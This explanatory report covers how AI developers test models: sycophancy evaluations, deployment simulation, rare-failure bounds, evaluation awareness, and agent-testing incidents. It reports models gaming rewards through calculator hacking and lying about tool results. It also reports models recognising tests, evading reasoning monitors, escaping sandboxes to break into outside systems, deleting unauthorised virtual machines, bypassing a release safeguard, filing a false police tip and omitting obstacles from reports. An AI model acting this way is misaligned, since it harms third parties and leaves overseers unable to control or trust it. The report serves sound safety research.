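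OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the update's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company wants ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

These explanations are compatible, because a commercial measure can select for flattery without anyone intending it. The company's interest in daily use helped determine what the A/B test counted, and the missing evaluation meant that no measurement counted against HH. The quick rollback suggests that OpenAI was not pursuing use regardless of the consequences, though public ridicule was also bad for business.

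The pressure continued after the rollback. GPT-5 validated users less, and some found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy tests in later releases

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions alone, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to run a trial phase for volunteers and to announce small updates more fully.

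The first promise had produced results by August 2025. OpenAI scored models on a fixed set of conversations that might provoke sycophancy, where lower scores were better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. This time OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in real conversations. In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users, and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

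OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive, which is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. But if the same grader produces both the reward and the test result, a model can improve its score by learning what the grader misses, just as HH had learned what users like. The measurements on real conversations are better evidence only if they use a different grader or people have checked the grader.

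In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI has tested later releases for problems with emotional reliance and mental health by having a simulated user keep talking to the model, so that problems can develop over a long exchange. Neither the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update of ChatGPT's default models, lists a section on sycophancy in its contents. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders cannot compare the scores of successive releases. The emotional reliance tests do not fill this gap, because a model can praise a bad business plan without making the user dependent on the model.

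Anthropic has published more detail on sycophancy in ordinary use. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it had a model grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when the user pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not. Evaluations that end after one reply would miss much of this sycophancy.

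Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship conversations that imitated these patterns. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations from partway through. Earlier models had been sycophantic in these conversations, which users had shared through the feedback buttons. A separate grader judged the new answers. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test may exaggerate the improvement because it used conversations in which older models had failed, and a new model could do better on those without being better overall. Anthropic also cautions that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because so much else changes between models.

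Even with good evaluations, a developer has to decide what to do when the evidence conflicts. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests with simulated users, the share of acceptable answers in conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous default model to 90.1 per cent for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers, and OpenAI released the model while it continued to investigate the difference. These experiments were better evidence than the 2025 online test because they measured bad answers rather than whether users were pleased. But the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and a model could get worse at such cases without much effect on an average over ordinary traffic.

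## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

An experiment with real users, like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, can show how often a model gives bad answers in ordinary use, but only by exposing people to the model. In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for estimating such rates before release. The new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on several models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

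### Stress tests and representative samples

Someone testing the online shop might place orders for 10, -1 and 1,000,000 mugs. These orders are good for exposing bugs, but the tester can't use the share that fail to estimate how many customers the shop will overcharge next week. That estimate requires a random sample of real orders.

Most safety evaluations of language models are stress tests. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21 per cent of the harassment prompts. In a sample of real traffic, the rate of harassment was 63.4 per 100,000 replies, about 330 times lower.

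The gap matters more because the two rates don't always rise and fall together, as figures from Williams and colleagues show. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe answers to the challenging prompts on violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts on non-violent crime, but gave 11.4 per 100,000 in real use.

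A random sample of conversations may contain none of the rare requests that could do the most damage, so OpenAI still relies on stress tests and red teaming for those.

### The five steps

Deployment simulation works as follows:

1. Sample: pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate: have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
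3. Audit: search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Estimate: write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. Check: after the release, apply the same graders to real replies and compare.

The last step makes the method similar to debugging as Zeller describes it, because the forecast can turn out to be wrong. Developers rarely make numerical predictions about what a model will do in use.

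The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and any earlier replies came from the old model. The method can therefore miss behaviors that build up over several exchanges between a user and the new model. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. Business accounts, API customers and conversations with attached files were left out, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

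They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool had returned. One category covered replies that reinforce delusions, but sycophancy had no category of its own.

### How good were the forecasts?

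The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

One question was whether each behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of some harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where the Challenging Prompts offered a comparison. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the prompts gave no basis for predicting a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right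 in nine out of ten and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right.

The simulation also predicts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, predicting no change would probably also give a high correlation, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model.

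The researchers had therefore registered a harder test, in which the simulation had to beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. It failed. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
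| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To score a forecast rate p for a behaviour that appeared in K of N real replies, the researchers used

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is high when the forecast made the observed count improbable. The simulation had a lower loss than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. The researchers had first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. They corrected it after seeing the outcomes.

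Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation forecast better than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse for six of the nine that changed less. But developers learn how much each rate changed only after the release, so they can't use this pattern to decide beforehand which forecasts to trust. The better argument for the method is that it can warn of a change, which assuming no change can never do. For example, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

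### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behaviour, first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The simulation had predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

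Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step three can find a new fault. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and report that it would have exposed the behaviour in advance. But they ran this test after OpenAI already knew about the fault, and the behaviour was fairly common. They call the result "limited positive evidence". They found no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so they had nothing else to test the audit on. Planting several faults, as in the auditing games, would give a better idea of what the audit misses.

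### Finding the source of the errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and users were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. They isolated the effect of the change in traffic by comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

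Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main flaw was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves customers, and they have since changed this. Like the faults in Claude's servers, this problem seems to have been in ordinary software around the model, which engineers can repair.

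Traffic was unstable but had a smaller effect. For many behaviours, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than it changed when a new model replaced the old one, though OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the latest ones might work better.

Improving the simulation can make old forecasts harder to check. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it had changed the method so much since GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. A new replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations again had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and some of the errors were too large to be due to chance.

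### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a tester grades N replies and finds no failures. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If 100,000 replies contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 per cent, or about one in 33,000 replies. A model that fails at that rate could still fail many times after release, because deployed models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

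| Replies tested, none bad | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion replies, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a test that cannot rule out 30,000 cases is not reassuring when the failure could kill someone.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound for a sample with no detected failures doubles to 6/N.

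Unknown kinds of failure are harder to rule out because an auditor may not recognise the first example as part of a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they could rule out only new behaviours that occurred in at least 0.00286 per cent of conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If they had looked for a known behaviour and found no examples, they could have ruled out a rate almost seven times lower.

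OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion.

Williams and colleagues suggest that testers can lower the limit by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for this in the estimate. If a certain failure could happen only in the 1 per cent of conversations that mention chemistry, 100,000 replies without the failure from those conversations would bound its overall rate at 0.00003 per cent. But the tester has to know where the failure can occur, which is often uncertain.

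### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request might have had one chance in a thousand of complying, or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability and use it to predict future failures.

They can often calculate it without waiting for a failure. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the tokens in a particular harmful sentence gives the chance that it will write that sentence. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the most dangerous requests, it roughly follows

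−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a pattern like this.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. Increasing n tenfold has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by a third of its current value.

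| Requests (n) | Exponent | Elicitation probability exceeded by one request in n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

A test that tried each of 1,000 such requests once would probably find nothing. But among 100,000 requests, the worst one would probably work about once in 60 attempts, and someone who noticed could keep repeating it.

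The researchers tested this on Claude models, using 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

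Most of these experiments tested one exact sentence per substance, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75 per cent of the time. This version takes a lot of computation because it needs at least 100 answers to every request.

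The method shares some weaknesses with deployment simulation. It assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues also tested jumps of at most about a thousandfold. They expect the pattern to hold for larger jumps, but going from 100,000 test requests to a billion would be a ten-thousandfold jump, and nobody has generated enough requests to check a forecast for a billion.

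### Models that recognise a test

The discount function returns the same price whether a customer or a tester calls it. A language model may behave differently in a test, because its input often shows that it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use.

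Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor check the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor checked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the model's work. The table shows the percentage of transcripts that met each criterion.

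| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

The copy correctly labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

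A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. On the mathematics contest, GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading, and doing so would have given it little reason to change its answers. The tests for scheming and reward hacking are more worrying, because the model often reasoned about oversight and the monitors rated the effect on its decisions as much larger than in the simulated conversations.

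The problem seems to be growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent in an early version of the model to 20.6 per cent in a later one. In another post, OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

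Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues because the user's messages are genuine. But the figures for GPT-5.2 come from the easiest case, in which the model continued its own past conversations and mostly needed only text.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. To replay the task, the tester must supply a result for every call, including calls the old model never made. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems would give real results, but the model could then delete data or leak secrets during the test. Some tests of agents have reached live systems.

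Williams and colleagues used a second language model to make up the results. To help it, they gave this simulator:

- the original conversation, so that the same call could get the same result, including any errors;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

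They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they gave a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had it pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four, where 50 per cent is chance. The judge and the simulator both relied on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect flaws that this one missed. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share was about 42 per cent.

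The forecasts for agents have been checked less than those for ChatGPT, but one prediction came true. The simulation showed GPT-5.6 Sol taking more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one of those sessions, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it cleared out three others without asking.

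To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance if the flags are independent. In one flagged case, a safeguard allowed code to go live only from a project's main branch. The user had asked for an urgent release from another branch, and Astra edited the release script to make an exception. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower.

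Evaluation awareness complicates this comparison. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. Those tasks could still include some in which a model recognised the simulation but its reasoning did not show it.

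### Public conversations for outside testers

Only the developer has recent conversations with its models, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with private data.

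Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of comparisons. Old conversations can also expose faults that are new to the model being tested. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations were with models that didn't do this.

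About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting, so WildChat is a poor guide to longer work with tools. Forecasting errors for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results, were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

Outsiders also cannot normally read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the model concealed uncertainty.

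Because WildChat is public, testers can also use it to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sampled replies from 15 models made by four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri uses invented, dramatic situations, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts, but they don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI model produced almost the same ranking.

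### What the graders can see

Step five compares the forecast with a second set of grades, which can contain the same errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 cases per 100,000 to both the forecast and the observed rate. That is more than the entire observed rate for extremism or self-harm in GPT-5.4. The two figures would agree well even though both were wrong. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but it acknowledges that the one for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms.

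That grader also depends on the model's written reasoning, because it counts a fact as fabricated only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If a later model kept inventing facts but stopped writing down its doubts, the measured rate would fall. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to include incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to do so. The news site Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, as "deeply worried" by this trend. The same change could also explain part of Astra's better result in the simulated coding tasks, where the monitor judged misalignment from the reasoning.

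Replaying past conversations is also limited because people ask for what they think a model can do, so past traffic contains few of the requests they will make once a new model can do more. New tools, world events and the school year also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues had good results when one GPT-5 model replaced another, but they warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. For a new kind of product, such as the always-on agents that OpenAI described in September 2026, there may be hardly any earlier conversations to replay.

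## When tests of AI agents stopped a release or went wrong

Instead of replaying old tasks, testers can give an unreleased agent new ones and watch it work. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. In September 2026, tests of an agent led OpenAI to hold back its next flagship model. In other tests that year, at OpenAI, Anthropic and outside organisations, models broke into computers whose owners had nothing to do with the tests.

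### Testing something that acts

A tester can judge a chatbot's reply by reading it. Over an agent's many steps, a small chance of going wrong at each one adds up. If every step has a probability p of exceeding what the user allowed, and the steps are independent, the chance that a task of n steps goes wrong somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance p of going wrong at each step is 0.1 per cent, a ten-step task goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and a 500-step task 39 per cent of the time. Tests made of short tasks would therefore make this agent look nearly harmless. These figures assume that steps are independent, which real steps are not, since an agent that is denied access once may try several other ways in.

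The final answer is also a poor guide to how the agent reached it. An agent may report the right figure without mentioning that it came from a database the agent had no permission to enter.

The discount function returns a price and changes nothing, so a programmer can call it repeatedly without affecting later tests. An agent that orders mugs from the shop uses up stock, so its second run starts with fewer mugs available. Programmers test code that changes data on a copy of the database, which they reset after each run. Testers can't reset a website they don't control, and it may have changed by the time they try to reproduce a failure.

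When an agent submits a form or deletes a file on a live system during a test, the effect is real, whereas a chatbot's dangerous answer to a tester stays in a log.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was never released. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week later. It then paused training new models for two weeks to improve its monitoring and isolate its test environments.

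OpenAI also built a test of scope, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and counts how often it goes beyond the authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released on 3 September, reports a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The new model's system card lists further tests of whether it obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. In one, the model works on hard hacking problems with a honeypot, a planted temptation, within reach. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

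OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan at the end of September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems work, as saying that the model had improved greatly at complex reasoning but missed the company's thresholds for staying within its permissions and for telling users clearly what it had done. When testers blocked the normal route to a goal, the model tended to get round the restriction, hide its progress and try tools it had no authority to use.

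Gangwar describes a cancellation and 梁 a postponement. In both accounts, a bad result on a measure of the unwanted behaviour was enough for OpenAI to stop the launch. The company's checks had failed to stop its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, when it had no such measure.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, the two thresholds or the model's scores. It is therefore unclear whether the model failed the scope test on which its predecessor had scored zero, which would be a regression, or failed a harder test. The predecessor's score of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

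GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. No public account documents any retraining of GPT-6.1 or states whether GPT-6.2 was developed from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's main findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

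That is close to one of the two faults that reportedly stopped the release of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, but without knowing the thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted a milder form of it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, argues that if evaluations are becoming more misleading, an unchanged score means the problem is getting worse.

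### What Claude did on real websites

A test can stop a release only if someone notices what the model did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took on other people's websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed a token or a fee that protected some data. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the impact minimal.

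During a routine task, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, and Anthropic discovered this two months later, according to Loupia (2026) in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*. The tip had been marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

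Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of old transcripts that began in July (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). It first searched cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection, then tests that deliberately allowed one. It was looking for serious break-ins, and turned to lesser cases only after it found no more serious ones.

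Other incidents also took weeks or months to discover. 梁 describes an OpenAI agent that was looking for data on 18 June and was repeatedly denied access to an Australian health statistics site. The agent bypassed the controls, read files that were not public and wrote a new file to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email that went unread for about two weeks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the discovery to August.

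| Incident | Time before the developer noticed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | One week |
| Claude's false police tip | Two months |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian government site | About two months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 on an outside system | About seven months |

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), such delays happened partly because the company usually had software review only a sample of transcripts after evaluations ran, which could easily miss rare cases. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran.

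Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of tests that had also been online, including the one from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. This scan found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about similar break-ins, but all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the scan would catch incidents that look different.

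Rijo points out that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the incidents happened, which they would need to know to compare one Claude model with another.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches this behaviour. The software blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those.

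### Sealed tests and live tests

Disconnecting a test from the internet protects people outside it, but only if the isolation works. OpenAI's models got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about. In the four serious Claude incidents, a configuration error had left the test connected to the open internet, so Claude didn't have to break out. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

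Sealing a test also changes what it measures. Testers can't learn how an agent handles real websites if the agent never visits one. Some tasks are impossible without a connection, and Anthropic warns that agents then tend to look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to go beyond what they are permitted to do. Testers can have a second model invent the websites' responses, as in deployment simulation, but the agent may notice that they are fake.

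In the Claude incidents, evaluation awareness may have made the models behave worse, although the usual worry is that it makes a model behave too well in a test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. When the models later saw evidence that they were online, they may have explained it away and carried on with the exercise. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning. It also blames recklessness, since the models were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test. A model that truly believed the targets were imaginary might behave well with real ones, but a reckless model would not.

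A live test avoids the false description but puts outsiders at risk. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off so that the institute could measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Even this test did not settle what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet and was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

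Nine in 43 is 21 per cent. At that rate, someone who ran the test three times would have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers therefore need many runs, but each run on the live internet could hurt someone. By the 3/N rule, a tester needs about 300 runs without a violation to show that a model leaves its scope in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 runs would produce about three incidents.

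The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate cyber evaluations from the internet by default. Before a test, the tester should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, and should check that the task can be solved. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a configuration error gives the model access. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope. Anthropic will allow live internet access only where it and the tester can establish that out-of-scope runs will reliably be caught and stopped.

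These rules make a test safer but a little less like ordinary use. Customers seldom list everything an agent must not touch, so a model that stays within the limits set out in a carefully worded prompt may still overstep when those limits are unwritten. A monitor that halts the run also prevents testers from seeing whether the model would have stopped on its own.

### A possible cause in training

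Containment does not explain why a model went out of scope. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, which is cheating that earns a reward in training, is part of the cause.

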